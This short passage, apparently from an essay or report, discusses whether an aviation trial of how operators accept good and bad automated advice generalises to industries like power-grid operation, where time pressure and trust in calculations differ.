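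Developers in these industries can borrow the design of an aviation trial, with planted errors and separate acceptance rates for good and bad advice, but they cannot assume its results will apply to their own operators. A grid operator with 20 minutes and a power-flow result on the screen may catch far more errors than an air traffic controller with 40 seconds, or fewer if the operator assumes that the calculation has already caught them.
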